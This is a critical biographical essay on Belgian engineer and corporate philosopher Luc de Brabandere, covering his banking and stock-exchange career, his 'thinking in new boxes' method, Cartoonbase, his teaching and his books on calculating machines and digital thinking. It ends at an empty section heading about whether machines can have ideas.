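# Luc de Brabandere: from engineer and banker to philosopher of business and technology

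## Engineer, bank computing manager and head of the Brussels Stock Exchange, 1971 to 1991

Luc de Brabandere is a Belgian engineer and mathematician who managed computer systems at a large bank and then managed the Brussels Stock Exchange. He later made a second career as a "corporate philosopher", much of it at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. By corporate philosophy he means using definitions and criteria to help organisations reason rigorously where they have no numbers, which is in a sense an engineer's project.

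Most accounts of his life are short biographies from employers, schools and publishers, and should be read with some care. The fullest, Coursalytics' *Luc de Brabandere*, is a course directory's copy of a text from the Solvay Brussels School of Economics and Management, where he teaches. BCG's *Luc de Brabandere* is a consultant's profile that opens with an invitation to prospective clients. IMD's *Luc de Brabandere*, from a business school, calls him a "polymath". Penguin Random House's *Luc De Brabandere* goes directly from the stock exchange to BCG, giving no dates and omitting the ten years between them. None of these organisations had much reason to look into a failure or a quarrel. Agreement among them is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may copy one another. The list of his early posts on Coursera, an online-course platform, matches BCG's almost word for word, so the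 two count as one source.

### The engineering degree

According to Coursera, de Brabandere qualified as a civil engineer in applied mathematics at the Catholic University of Louvain in 1971. "Civil engineer" translates *ingénieur civil*, the Belgian university degree in any branch of engineering, not just construction. BCG and Coursalytics list the degree as a "BA, applied mathematics", which omits the engineering.

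According to Coursalytics, de Brabandere began studying applied mathematics at 20 and took over the stock exchange at 41. BCG dates that post from 1990, so he turned 20 in about 1968 or 1969, two or three years before he graduated. A Belgian engineering degree took five years, so he probably took up applied mathematics as his speciality at 20, after the general first years of the course.

### Computing at the Générale de Banque

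According to Coursalytics, he joined the Société Générale de Banque, later renamed the Générale de Banque, in 1974. None of the biographies covers the years between 1971 and 1974.

Coursalytics and BCG also differ on what he did at the bank. Coursalytics says he started as head of information systems. BCG lists two jobs, computer scientist and information services manager, without starting dates. BCG's version is more plausible, since a man of about 25 is more likely to have started as a specialist and risen to manager than to have taken charge of a large bank's computing on arrival. Both say he left in 1989. He wrote his first two books while he worked there, *Les Infoducs* (1985) on telecommunications networks and *Le Latéroscope* (1989) on creativity.

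Van Vyve (2023), in *We must return to the original spirit of the investor*, interviewed de Brabandere for Easyvest, a Belgian firm that manages portfolios for private savers. He said he had started in banking fifty years earlier, a round figure roughly consistent with 1974, and remembered a job market without unemployment. The director of credits, who was in charge of lending, was then the star of the bank. "By exaggerating a little", he said, anyone who did not reach that post had failed in life.

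Then the bank built a trading room, where dealers buy and sell on the financial markets, and de Brabandere took charge of its computer systems. Fifteen years after he had started, traders were the bank's stars. A lender earns interest over years and has to know the borrower, because the bank loses its money if the borrower fails. A trader earns the difference between two prices, perhaps within the hour, and need know little about the company behind the security. By de Brabandere's account, deals became more important than investments, and financial engineering then cut finance off from the real economy.

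De Brabandere concluded that "short-term investing" is an oxymoron, as he told Van Vyve. To invest is to commit oneself, as an entrepreneur does, and nobody commits himself to something he means to drop at once. He saw the short-term trader as closer to a casino gambler, who bets on a number but does not invest in it. He wanted investors to recover the outlook of the old "credit man", who thought long term, knew his job and behaved responsibly.

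This is a small example of corporate philosophy. He takes a term that people use loosely, sets a criterion for it (here, the time horizon) and shows that a common phrase does not meet it. A trader could accept the definition and still argue that quick trading is useful, even if it is betting, because it provides an immediate buyer when patient investors sometimes have to sell early. His claim about the real economy is a stronger criticism, but it is a factual claim, and in the interview he supported it only with what he had seen at one bank.

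The setting was also a friendly one. Easyvest sells long-term investment in the whole market, without bets on single shares or sectors, and de Brabandere told his interviewer that the approach was "completely rational", because nobody beats the market in the long run. He compared those who think otherwise to the majority of drivers who believe they drive better than average, which he called obviously impossible. (Strictly it is impossible only if "average" means the median. A few terrible drivers can pull the mean down far enough for most people to be above it.)

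### The reform of the stock exchange, 1988 to 1990

When de Brabandere left the bank, the Brussels exchange was in the middle of its largest reform in more than fifty years. *La réforme de la Bourse de Bruxelles* (Duterme, 2021) reconstructs how the reform came about. It relies largely on an interview with Bernard Snoy, the finance minister's chief of staff, and on his private papers, so it mostly shows the reform as one of its makers remembers it, though Duterme is much more sceptical of the result than Snoy.

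The rules dated from 1935 and gave the stockbrokers, the *agents de change*, a monopoly on most trades in listed securities, even when the customer had come to a bank. The brokers' own representative body, the Stock Exchange Commission, set the commissions that customers paid and the conditions for listing a company or becoming a broker. The banks wanted more direct access to the market, while the brokers wanted to keep their position. Finance Minister Mark Eyskens brought the two sides together in a commission, but they did not reach an agreement.

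Philippe Maystadt succeeded Eyskens on 9 May 1988. He came from the left wing of the Christian Social Party and knew little about finance, and bankers were nervous about him. He chose Snoy, an economist who had worked at the World Bank and the European Commission, as his chief of staff. Snoy brought in Charles Goldfinger, a consultant who had trained as an architect, written a book on the new global finance, and worked at the World Bank and at SWIFT, the interbank messaging company.

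In a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the minister explained that the old negotiation had resumed in May under the ministry's secretary general and broken down again in July. By then Maystadt had commissioned a confidential study from Goldfinger for 800,000 francs, which Duterme puts at about 35,000 euros in today's money. A first version was ready on 29 July and the final one on 31 August 1988.

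Goldfinger compared Brussels with London, Amsterdam and Paris and found it far behind. He proposed ending the brokers' monopoly, so that fewer and stronger firms would handle trades, and deregulating commissions, so that trading would cost less. He also wanted to computerise the market and add newer products such as options and futures. Duterme notes that the figures behind the comparison were thin and that some came from a financial magazine and a student's thesis. Nevertheless, Goldfinger's proposals of August 1988 already contained all the main elements of the 1990 law.

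The remaining work was mostly to get people to accept Goldfinger's proposals. From September, Maystadt chaired a new commission of bankers and brokers to consider them. The brokers on it came mainly from the large firms, which stood to gain when small competitors closed. Their leader, Jean Peterbroeck, ran the largest broking firm and was an old friend of Léo Goldschmidt, who spoke for the banks. The small brokers saw the threat and founded a defence union in October, but it had little effect. The commission's report, delivered on 5 December 1988, was very close to Goldfinger's proposals. A second, still more select group added a lower tax on bond interest and rules for collective investment funds.

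Parliament took up the bill in the spring of 1990. Deputies passed it by 108 votes to nine in the final vote on 29 November, and it became the law of 4 December 1990. Brokers now had to work through stockbroking companies, which banks and foreign firms could gradually take control of.

Weyts (1990), in *Projet de loi relatif aux opérations financières et aux marchés financiers*, reported the minister's case for these changes to the Senate. Maystadt wanted to bring back to Brussels the trade in Belgian shares that was drifting to London, and warned that without action the capital of Europe could disappear from the financial map. Duterme argues that nobody had reliable evidence that trade was moving to London, and that the danger turned out to be largely illusory.

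The reformers' view of the purpose of a stock market, though, was close to the one de Brabandere would put to Van Vyve three decades later. Maystadt told the senators that a financial centre existed to steer savings into the most judicious investments, and that a growing volume of transactions was not an end in itself. Snoy had written in 1988 that speculation was the most pathological side of the financial revolution.

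### General manager, 1990 to 1991

According to Coursalytics, the minister of finance in charge of this reform appointed de Brabandere, then 41, managing director of the exchange. The biography does not name the minister, but the description and the date fit only Maystadt. BCG lists de Brabandere as general manager from 1990 to 1991 and does not say who appointed him. The business school CEDEP also uses "managing director". The two titles are probably English translations of the same French title.

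Either way, the post was managerial, and the exchange's chairman was its more prominent spokesman. Van Rompuy (1990) recorded in *Projet de loi relatif aux opérations financières et aux marchés financiers* that when the Chamber's finance committee wanted the exchange's views on the bill, it heard Peterbroeck, who chaired the Stock Exchange Commission. The senators later paid a working visit to the exchange where, according to Weyts, they talked with members of the Commission about the tax on trades and the brokers who would lose their livelihoods.

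Nothing connects de Brabandere with the design of the reform. Goldfinger had set out its main lines in August 1988, when de Brabandere was still at the bank. Duterme, who follows the process closely, never mentions de Brabandere.

De Brabandere could not have brought in the computers either, despite his background, because electronic trading began too early. In Didden's (1992) *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 4 décembre 1990*, a report for the Senate's finance committee, the chairman of the Stock Exchange Commission explains that the electronic trading system, CATS, had been running since early 1989. Euronext's *25th anniversary electronic trading system on Brussels Stock Exchange* (2014) is consistent with this, since the company marked the anniversary in January 2014. By early 1992 the system carried the 125 most liquid securities. The rest, about a fifth of the volume, still changed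 hands the old way, with buyers and sellers meeting to settle one price a day.

Didden's report does not name de Brabandere, but it is the best evidence of what happened at the exchange in those two years. Turnover fell 23 per cent in 1990 and another 10 per cent in 1991. The building caught fire at the end of 1990. The new law turned the brokers' association into a company with the stockbroking firms as shareholders. A drafting error in the law also removed the legal basis for charging companies that wanted a listing, so the exchange lost that income. Belfox, a new options and futures market in which the exchange held 38.3 per cent, was delayed because an English supplier did not deliver the trading system on time.

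The exchange lost 153.8 million francs in 1991. The chairman attributed this mainly to exceptional costs: 97 million from the fire, 65 million in write-downs of software and 17.5 million in write-downs of computer equipment. Ordinary business also ran a deficit of about 160 million. Total expenses rose from 472 million francs in 1990 to 560 million in 1991. The 1992 budget cut them to 398 million, which the chairman credited to a serious restructuring of the exchange's services.

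Neither Didden nor Duterme connects de Brabandere with any particular decision, and the biographies give only his job title. A general manager would normally have had a hand in much of this, and a former head of computing might have had views on the software. He quit in 1991 and went into business consulting, according to a single sentence in Coursalytics, which gives no reason. The bad year, the restructuring and the change of ownership all happened around then, and any or none of them may have played a part.

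## Philosophy studies, the Boston Consulting Group, Cartoonbase and teaching, from 1991

De Brabandere moved into consulting in 1991 and joined BCG ten years later. According to Coursalytics, he returned to the Catholic University of Louvain in 1994, in his mid-forties, to study philosophy.

From 1997 he also chaired the National Geographic Institute, Belgium's state mapping agency. His term ended in 1999 according to Coursalytics, but in 1998 according to BCG and Coursera, which again count as one source. None of these sources includes anything about his work there.

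### The philosophy degree

The biographies all list a philosophy degree from Louvain, but they differ on its year and level. Coursalytics dates it to 2002, while Coursera and CEDEP date it to 2003. He may have finished during the 2002–2003 academic year.

The level of his philosophy degree is less certain. BCG lists a "PhD, philosophy". Coursalytics lists the same qualification, but its main text mentions only "a degree". In a biographical note to Haanaes and de Brabandere's *The art of thinking in a digital world* (2026), an account of a book talk, IMD also says he has a PhD. His publisher Peter Lang mentions only "degrees".

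The evidence for a PhD is weaker than three sources would suggest. The qualifications on Coursalytics match BCG's word for word, and that text reduces his engineering degree to a "BA", so it could be wrong about his philosophy degree too. IMD's version may also come from BCG, because Knut Haanaes, the IMD professor who hosted the talk, is a former BCG colleague. None of the three sources names a thesis, and a web search found no Louvain thesis by him, though the university's own catalogue would be the place to settle it. Eight or nine years is long enough for a doctorate, but the simplest explanation is that he took an ordinary philosophy degree and somebody mistranslated it as a PhD.

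### Partner, Fellow and senior advisor

BCG lists him as a partner from 2001 to 2008, a Fellow from 2008 to 2017, and now a senior advisor. According to Coursalytics, he joined as a vice president specialising in organisational change, responsible for developing creativity in connection with strategy. Consultancies often gave their partners the title of vice president, so the two titles probably refer to the same post.

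As a BCG Fellow, de Brabandere developed the research topic "thinking in new boxes". The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, gives the same dates for his fellowship. He became a senior advisor before it ended. *Thinking in New Boxes*, his 2016 article for the trade association MedTech Europe, lists both titles in its author note and places him in the Paris office. BCG now places him in Brussels. A CEDEP biography from 2019 or later still calls him a Fellow, apparently because CEDEP has not updated it.

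### Rigour without numbers

Haanaes and de Brabandere describe two worlds inside every organisation. The first consists of accounts, data and other measurable things. Corporate philosophy is meant for the second, which consists of language, values and strategy, where precision matters as much but spreadsheets don't help.

De Brabandere's example of a good criterion is a doctor telling a cyclist to ride only as fast as he can while still holding a conversation. The cyclist can check this at any moment, even though it contains no number. "Don't ride too fast" is too vague to follow. "Stay under 145 heartbeats a minute" is exact, but de Brabandere thinks it is no more useful.

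He is a little too hard on the heart-rate limit, since even a cheap watch can display it. Still, 145 beats a minute may be easy for one rider and very hard for another, while the conversation rule adjusts to the rider, the hill and the weather. But exercise physiologists, who call this rule the "talk test", trust it because they have compared it with measured effort. A manager who invents a criterion for team spirit usually has nothing to compare it with.

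De Brabandere taught the same idea at Louvain. The outline of his course, UCLouvain's *Approche philosophique du management et de l'innovation* (2012), lists motivation, creativity, ethics, team spirit and closeness to the customer as things that no figures measure. Many companies would disagree, because they calculate a motivation score from staff surveys every year. A more defensible version of his claim is that such a score means little until somebody has defined motivation.

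### To change is to change twice

De Brabandere published *The Forgotten Half of Change: Achieving Greater Creativity Through Changes in Perception* in 2005, while he was a partner at BCG. The forgotten half is the change in how people see things. He reserves the word "creativity" for this and uses "innovation" for changes to the things themselves. A lasting change needs both, hence his slogan "to change is to change twice".

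He illustrates this with a merger of companies A and B into company C. The new company has a name, a board and an organisation chart, but he argues that it does not truly exist as long as its staff think of themselves as "ex-A" and "ex-B". Similarly, somebody who is always late can schedule fewer meetings, but will go on being late unless their attitude to punctuality changes.

Haanaes and de Brabandere add that the change of perception has to come first. The merger fits this order badly, because the lawyers create company C on a particular day and the staff get used to it over the following years. Some changes probably don't need both halves, either. Alan Iny, de Brabandere's co-author at BCG, said on Chicago Booth's *Thinking in New Boxes*, a business school podcast, that a company can innovate without creativity by copying somebody else. The slogan is more useful as a warning about changes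 that depend on people's loyalties and habits than as a general law.

### Thinking in new boxes

De Brabandere and Iny turned these ideas into a method in *Thinking in New Boxes*, which Random House published in September 2013. In an article for The Economist Group's marketing blog, they define a box as any belief, concept, working hypothesis or other mental model that people use to interpret the world.

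People need boxes because the world is too large and ambiguous to take in whole. A sales director cannot think about every customer separately, so she thinks about segments. The segments are not the market, just as Magritte's painting of a pipe, captioned "This is not a pipe", is not a pipe. De Brabandere regards every such simplification as a hypothesis that is never fully true, and people run into trouble when they forget this. CEDEP quotes his example of the white plastic card that opens a hotel room. As long as people call it a key, they may miss everything else it could do.

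De Brabandere and Iny want people to build several new boxes and choose among them, instead of following the usual advice to "think outside the box". In BCG's presentation of the book, they object that people often do not know which box they are supposed to leave, or where to look once they have left it. According to BCG's summary of the theory, a mind that faces endless possibilities feels adrift and tends to fall back into the familiar box. Iny told Chicago Booth that the result is a brainstorm with snacks and flip charts that people enjoy for three hours but that produces nothing practical.

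Consulting Magazine's *Thinking in New Boxes* (2014) lists the five steps of the method. With Iny's examples from the podcast added, they work roughly like this:

1. Doubt everything. People write down the assumptions they already hold and pick out those that may be ready for a change. "Everything" is an exaggeration. Southwest, the first low-cost airline, gave up mixed fleets and travel agents, but Iny would not have an airline question the priority of safety.
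2. Probe the possible. They look again at the world around them, with better questions. Iny prefers concrete ones. A company worried about ageing, urbanisation and the rise of India might ask what a family picnic in Bangalore will look like in five years.
3. Diverge. They produce many candidate boxes, including odd ones. One exercise is to describe Starbucks without the word "coffee". If it is a place to work, it could rent out meeting rooms. If it is a place to spend time, it needs sofas and music.
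4. Converge. They bring analysis back in and choose which boxes to use.
5. Re-evaluate relentlessly. The world keeps changing and a box does not, so every box eventually goes out of date. Henry Ford's idea of a simple black car for everybody was a superb box until customers wanted other colours and styles, which General Motors sold them.

The book specifies the early steps much better than the final choice. LeadershipNow (2013) quotes its advice to choose "carefully", while embracing the ambiguity of doing so. De Brabandere has since said that the last part of such a choice cannot be wholly rational, any more than a novelist's choice of title. A company therefore tests a new box mostly after adopting it, and even then there is no clear signal when the box fails. When a student asked how to know it was time for a new box, Iny replied "you won't", or at least not until it is too late, so he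 wants companies to keep checking.

### The case of Bic

One of the book's cases is Bic, the French maker of ballpoint pens. By Iny's account, Bic stopped thinking of itself as a pen company in the 1970s and began to see itself as a maker of plastic objects. A disposable razor is an obvious product for a company that makes cheap plastic objects, though it would be a ridiculous one for a pen company because it has nothing to do with writing.

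The new box did not do all the work. Iny imagined how the managers would have reacted. The head of manufacturing knows where to buy the plastic and has only to retool the machines. The head of sales can put lighters next to the pens, but razors need other shops. The finance director wants to see figures. Each has a different old box, so whoever proposes the razor has to persuade each of them separately. (Iny admitted that he had made some of this up, as the idea of razors actually came from the chief executive.)

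The story may be too neat. getAbstract, which summarises business books, retells it with a different new box, in which Bic moved from disposable pens to "all sorts of disposable products". The two boxes could lead to different products. A plastics company might go on to make buckets and a disposables company paper handkerchiefs, though lighters and razors fit both boxes. Once a company has succeeded, it is easy to find a box that makes its success look obvious, and hard to tell whether the managers had that box in mind beforehand. Iny's account also does not suggest that Bic went through anything like the five steps.

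### Does the method work?

De Brabandere and Iny wrote that they had "observed" this kind of creativity to be a key distinction between winners and losers. They did not say how many companies they observed or how they compared them. Their cases share the usual weakness of business cases, which is that they already knew how each one had turned out. Ford was slow to change its box and suffered. Hindustan Lever assumed that only the affluent bought detergent in India, and missed the poorer customers who were buying the cheaper Nirma. To learn much from these cases, a reader would also want to know about companies that adopted a bold new box and were ruined by it.

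Most of the other support comes from endorsements. BCG prints praise from executives at Lockheed Martin, PepsiCo and the Metropolitan Opera. It also quotes Keith Sawyer, a psychologist who studies creativity, as saying that the mind always thinks in boxes and the key is to find the right ones. This is expert support for the premise, but it does not show that the five steps lead to better boxes than an ordinary brainstorm. Researchers could test that without much difficulty by giving similar teams the same problem, training half of them in the method, and having judges rate the ideas without knowing which teams were trained.

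Iny comes closest to experimental evidence with an exercise about air travel. He asks a group how likely air travel is to fall by 96 per cent within five years, and people say zero or close to it. Then he asks them to imagine that it has happened and to explain how. They suggest video conferencing, cyber attacks, expensive energy or an Ebola outbreak. According to Iny, studies show that in a large enough group, the average answer to the original question then changes, after less than a minute of wild guessing and without any new facts.

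The changed answers were not necessarily better, because psychologists have found that imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely, whether or not it is. The exercise could therefore also create false alarms. But the guessers did rather well in this case. Iny gave the interview before the Covid-19 pandemic, and world air travel fell temporarily by more than 90 per cent in April 2020.

Iny told students who worried about risky decisions that managers never have perfect information and that several choices may be reasonable. He also accepted that a company may do well to copy others quickly or stick to low-risk projects, provided it does so deliberately. This is sensible, but it makes the method hard to fault, because a company's failure after changing its box can be put down to a reasonable risk, and its success without changing it to a deliberate choice.

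Another reply comes from the wider movement to bring philosophy into companies. In *Philosophie et management*, Guévorts (2009), a Belgian trainer who sells such work himself, argues that return on investment is the wrong test because the aim is to restore people's sense of meaning and responsibility in their work. His argument may suit a seminar on the meaning of work, but de Brabandere and Iny cannot use it because they promised their readers competitive advantage.

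Guévorts also reports a more basic objection from Xavier Pavie, a former manager who turned to philosophy. Pavie holds that philosophy has no real place in a company, because philosophy belongs to a community of free citizens and a company is a private and autocratic power. He would teach people philosophy before they join a company. De Brabandere's practice does not really answer this objection, since he mostly works with boards and executives, who already hold the power.

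His more modest claim in the IMD talk, that "the role of the philosopher in business is to clarify", is easier to accept. He recalled spending a day with a chief executive paralysed by competing priorities. By the evening the man was happy: "We are still nowhere, but now I know where I'm going to start." Pascal Laffineur, who runs the Belgian IT group NRB, was more tentative in NRB's *The meetings of the Écailler du Palais Royal*. He said that philosophy was rather new to him and that he thought it was going to bring him a lot in the future. Both remarks count for something as signs of satisfied clients, but Laffineur was expressing a hope.

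### Cartoonbase

De Brabandere also tries to clarify things with drawings, through Cartoonbase, a communications agency that he co-founded. The accounts of its founding conflict:

| Source | Founders | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Coursalytics | de Brabandere and Olivier Saive | around 2001, when he joined BCG |
| 2DGalleries | Olivier Saive and Luc Cromheecke | 2001 |
| Welcome to the Jungle | de Brabandere, Martin Saive and Thomas Doutrepont | 2017, after a first launch in 2000 |

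Olivier Saive and Cromheecke are Belgian comic artists, and 2DGalleries, a site for collectors of comic art, describes their company as a syndication business, which resold artists' work. Welcome to the Jungle's *Cartoonbase*, a recruitment profile, is fairly consistent with this. It says that the company first sold stock cartoons to organisations, which it calls a "flawed business model". Cartoonbase therefore probably began twice, as a cartoon library around 2000 or 2001 and as the present agency in 2017. De Brabandere's part in the cartoon library is less certain, since 2DGalleries does not mention him.

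The agency sells videos, infographics, branding, social media campaigns, workshops and live drawing at events. In its recruitment profile, it claims to have more than 30 staff in Brussels, Lausanne and Paris and over 200 clients. In Welcome to the Jungle's *Candidatures spontanées*, a newer page for job applicants, Cartoonbase calls itself a "creative consultancy" and describes a "Two Heads" approach, in which one person works out what the client is trying to say and a visual designer turns it into images.

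This suits de Brabandere's idea of clarity. A company can put off a decision by using a vague phrase in a strategy document, but an illustrator has to draw something, so somebody has to decide what the phrase means. A drawing is also an obvious simplification, so few people will mistake it for the thing itself. The danger is that a good cartoon can make a poor strategy look clear and likeable.

Doutrepont, who studied business engineering and philosophy, is the agency's managing director. Trends-Tendances, a Belgian business magazine, reports that he is expanding its consulting work and that the American design firm Ideo is one of his models. He told the magazine that presenting a vision without visuals is a contradiction in terms.

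### Teaching and the school board

De Brabandere's longest documented teaching post is at the Louvain School of Management. UCLouvain listed him as the teacher of a 30-hour master's course in 2012–13 and as late as 2017–18. The course covered the philosophy of management and innovation, and later of strategy and innovation. He built it around a model of how people think, and it moved from deduction and induction to strategic vision and scenario planning, with a "brief history of thought" from the syllogism to brainstorming. By the time of UCLouvain's *Approche philosophique de la stratégie et de l'innovation* (2017), both books on the reading list were his own. *Approche philosophique stratégie et innovation* (2026), a listing by the Brussels business school ICHEC, still includes the course for 2026–27, without a teacher's name.

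At École Centrale Paris, an engineering school, he made an online course for Coursera called *On Strategy: What Managers Can Learn from Philosophy*. According to CourseGraph's directory entry *On Strategy*, he reasoned that managers ought to know what ideas and models are, because a strategic vision is an idea and a business model is a model. The six lectures of the first part led from the Greek philosophers to the corporate world. CourseGraph dates a three-week run of the second part to April 2022.

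He also teaches at the Solvay Brussels School, though the biographies don't give a start date. CEDEP lists ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, among the places where he teaches, while Coursalytics says only that he collaborates with the university on projects. CEDEP included him in its Management & Philosophy programme, ten sessions between January and October 2022 that each paired a philosopher with a business leader. He was paired with Jean-Philippe Courtois, an executive vice president of Microsoft.

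He sat on the council of Wallonie-Bruxelles Enseignement (WBE), the public body that has run the French-speaking Community's own schools, with about 200,000 pupils and students, since September 2019. CEDEP and Coursalytics call him a "director", which could wrongly suggest an executive job. The council usually meets once a month and pays its ordinary members 125 euros before tax for each meeting.

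The council is also political, which CEDEP and Coursalytics don't mention. The parliament of the Wallonia-Brussels Federation elects the council's 16 members for the parliamentary term, in proportion to the parties' strength. Wallonie-Bruxelles Enseignement's *Rapport d'activités 2021* (2022) lists de Brabandere in one of the three seats of Écolo, the French-speaking green party, on both 1 January and 30 September 2021. That term ended with the June 2024 elections.

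## His books on calculation, creativity and digital technology, and what they say about AI

De Brabandere attributes his writing to a love of popularising. He told *Le Courrier du musée et de ses amis* (2016), the bulletin of Musée L, the university museum in Louvain-la-Neuve, that in all his many different jobs he had wanted to pass science on and tie it to concrete things.

*Les Infoducs* (1985) is about the convergence of telecommunication networks. De Brabandere apparently modelled the title on *oléoduc* (oil pipeline), so an *infoduc* would be a pipeline for information. *Le Latéroscope* (1989), on creativity, has a preface by Joël de Rosnay, a French scientist and futurist. Its title probably alludes to de Rosnay's *Le Macroscope* and to "lateral thinking", Edward de Bono's term for approaching a problem indirectly. Before he left the bank, de Brabandere had already written about both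 of his lasting subjects, information machines and how people get ideas.

### The calculating machines

His collection of calculators began with one that somebody had thrown away. In 1974, as a trainee at the Générale de Banque, he saw a mechanical calculator in a bin. The counter clerks had used it for years and called it a *moulinette*, after the hand-cranked kitchen mill, and they had worn the units figures so smooth that nobody could read them. He took it home and put it beside the slide rule from his student days and an early electronic pocket calculator from Hong Kong. (If he was a trainee in 1974, he can hardly have started as the bank's head of information systems.)

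In 1994 IBM asked him to write *Calculus*, a book about calculators that work without electricity. He told Musée L that he "entered philosophy" by reading biographies of great scientists for the book. That year he also went back to Louvain to study philosophy. The bulletin's timeline lists a "diploma" in the subject in 2003, which fits an ordinary degree better than a doctorate.

In 2015 he gave machines to the museum and to the Brussels Planetarium. When asked which machine he would take to a desert island, he chose a Curta, a miniature calculator with a hand crank. His had an open casing because its makers had used it to train technicians, and he liked that its purpose was to explain something.

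### Why carrying was hard

In an essay for the same bulletin, de Brabandere divides calculating devices into two families. Digital devices, from the abacus to the computer, represent numbers with symbols and give exact results. Analogue devices represent numbers with physical quantities and give approximate results.

The slide rule is the best-known analogue device. It relies on logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition: log 2 + log 3 = log 6. To multiply 2 by 3, a user lays a length of log 2 end to end with a length of log 3 and reads 6 off the scale. But the user has to judge the position by eye, and on a scale 25 centimetres long, the marks for 3,996 and 4,000 would be about a tenth of a millimetre apart.

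A digital machine has to tell those two numbers apart every time, and de Brabandere uses the sum 3,996 + 4 to show why that was difficult. Imagine four wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, showing 3, 9, 9 and 6. To add 3, the operator turns the units wheel three steps, and nothing else has to move. To add 4, the machine must do the following:

1. The units wheel passes from 9 to 0 and has to push the tens wheel forward by one.
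2. The tens wheel is already at 9, so it also passes to 0 and has to push the hundreds wheel.
3. The hundreds wheel does the same and pushes the thousands wheel from 3 to 4.

The result is 4,000, and one small turn of the first wheel has moved all four. If the wheels push one another, the operator's hand has to overcome the friction of the whole row at once, and a machine with many digits will jam. An abacus avoids the problem only because the user carries by hand. In mental arithmetic people carry from memory, and French children learn to say "I write five and I *retain* one".

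Blaise Pascal solved this in the 1640s, when he wanted to help his father check tax registers in Rouen. In his machine, the pascaline, each wheel gradually lifts a small weight as it turns towards 9. When the wheel passes from 9 to 0, the weight drops and pushes the next wheel one step. Because each wheel stores the energy for its own carry in advance, the row can in theory be any length.

The pascaline could not multiply directly. About thirty years later Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz designed a cylinder with nine teeth of different lengths, which held a number in place while the operator added it repeatedly. To multiply 115 by 6, the operator set 115 and turned the crank six times. De Brabandere adds that Peter the Great ordered one of these machines in about 1670 as a present for the emperor of China, although Peter was not born until 1672. The last mechanical calculators still used Leibniz's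 cylinder.

Later inventors mostly tried to make calculation faster. On the comptometer of 1887, a clerk pressed all the digits of a number at once, like a chord on a piano, and its advertisers called it "the machine gun of the office". De Brabandere told the museum that he considered such machines inventions more than creations, because he saw "a form of necessity" in them. That remark is also useful for thinking about AI.

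### From ideas to digital technology

De Brabandere founded the consultancy Paradygm with Jean-François Gosse in 1991, and many of his later books are for managers. *La valeur des idées* merges and updates three of them, *Le Management des idées*, *Le Plaisir des idées* and *Le Sens des idées*. The fourth edition of *Le plaisir des idées*, the practical companion to *La valeur des idées*, adds a chapter on cognitive biases, the mental shortcuts that people cannot do without but that sometimes lead to errors. Its examples include Coca-Cola's commercial flop. *Les mots et les choses de l'entreprise* takes its title from Michel Foucault's *Les Mots et les Choses* and its subtitle from de Brabandere's own course at Louvain. *Pensée magique, pensée logique* followed in 2008.

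De Brabandere returned to the history of computing in *Homo informaticus* (2020), an essay for the magazine Philosophy Now whose title resembles that of his French book *Homo informatix*. He argues that computer science is much older than the computer, because programming a machine to simulate thought first requires breaking thought down into parts, which the Greeks had begun to do. He presents the history since then as a series of attempts to join mathematics and logic, which Leibniz dreamed of uniting completely.

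He describes the successful attempts with Arthur Koestler's word "bisociation", the pairing of two seemingly unrelated things. (He calls Koestler a Nobel laureate, which Koestler was not.) René Descartes joined algebra to geometry. George Boole joined algebra to logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "A and B" is A × B, which equals 1 only when both are true. Claude Shannon then joined binary calculation to electrical relays. Two switches in series let a current through only when both are closed, so they compute A × B.

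This also solves Pascal's problem. In binary, 1 + 1 = 10, and adding two single digits, A and B, produces a carry only when both are 1. The carry is therefore A × B, and two switches can replace the falling weight.

De Brabandere writes that Leibniz's full dream will never come true because what is true and what is provable will always differ. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, cannot prove some true statements. De Brabandere concludes that logic and mathematics are "fundamentally irreconcilable", which goes further than the theorem. Mathematicians still use logic to prove things every day, though they cannot derive every truth from one fixed list of axioms.

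*Petite philosophie de la transformation digitale* (2019) is about the present. Debongnie (2019), in *Livres lus*, a short review for a medical alumni journal, counts it as his nineteenth book. De Brabandere starts from three changes. People used to think that matter was unlimited and information limited, and have found the reverse on both counts. Information has also replaced matter as the economy's centre of gravity. The last claim is harder to accept now that AI companies need so many chips, buildings and power stations.

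He also follows the mathematician Norbert Wiener in adding feedback to Aristotle's four kinds of cause. In feedback, an effect acts on its own cause, as when a boiler warms a room and the warmth makes the thermostat switch the boiler off.

The book's main idea about creativity is the zigzag, a change of direction that leads somewhere nobody would have reached by continuing in a straight line. His example is the Michelin guide, which began as a list of places to repair tyres and became a restaurant guide. The change was a little less abrupt than this suggests, since the first edition in 1900 already listed hotels. Debongnie suggests Cartoonbase's move from stock cartoons to videos as another example.

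### Three modes of thinking

De Brabandere brought these subjects together in *Be Logical – Be Creative – Be Critical* (2021), which he wrote with Lina Benmehrez. The book opens in the summer of 2008, when The Atlantic ran a cover story on whether Google was making people stupid and Wired ran one announcing the end of science. De Brabandere and Benmehrez argue that most people picture the future as the present plus some new technology, although technology only makes sense together with new mental models. In the BCG Henderson Institute podcast *Be Logical*, de Brabandere said that for a company this means using digital tools to reinvent itself instead of speeding up what it already does.

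*The Art of Thinking in a Digital World* has the same three commands as its subtitle and looks like a successor to the 2021 book, with ChatGPT added. Peter Lang published it in November 2024 with a 2025 copyright date. The publisher names de Brabandere as the author, while IMD credits Benmehrez and Jonas Leyder, a sociology graduate, as co-authors. De Brabandere calls it "my legacy".

The book treats thinking as a game that people play better once they know the rules, and divides it into logical, creative and critical modes. Peter Lang matches these to de Brabandere's three careers as a computer engineer, a consultant in creativity and a corporate philosopher. The match may be too neat, since he published a book on creativity while he was still running a bank's computers.

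The Michelin guide illustrates how the modes differ. A logical thinker reasons from what the company already believes and concludes that more motorists will have more punctures, so the guide should list more garages. A creative thinker changes the starting point and sees the readers as travellers who will want dinner. A critical thinker then asks whether most readers want restaurants, or whether the editors have been relying on a few friends who like eating out. A good decision may require moving between the three modes several times, which IMD calls "zigzag".

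For the critical mode, de Brabandere draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People think fast by taking shortcuts, and de Brabandere told Haanaes that cognitive bias is "the price we pay for speed". Early philosophy left little room for the creative mode. In an extract from the book, *Eureka! The art of creative thinking in a digital world* (2024), de Brabandere and his co-authors explain that for Plato all ideas already exist, so people can only remember them and cannot have new ones. Aristotle disagreed and held that the imagination produces images.

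### Can a machine have an idea?

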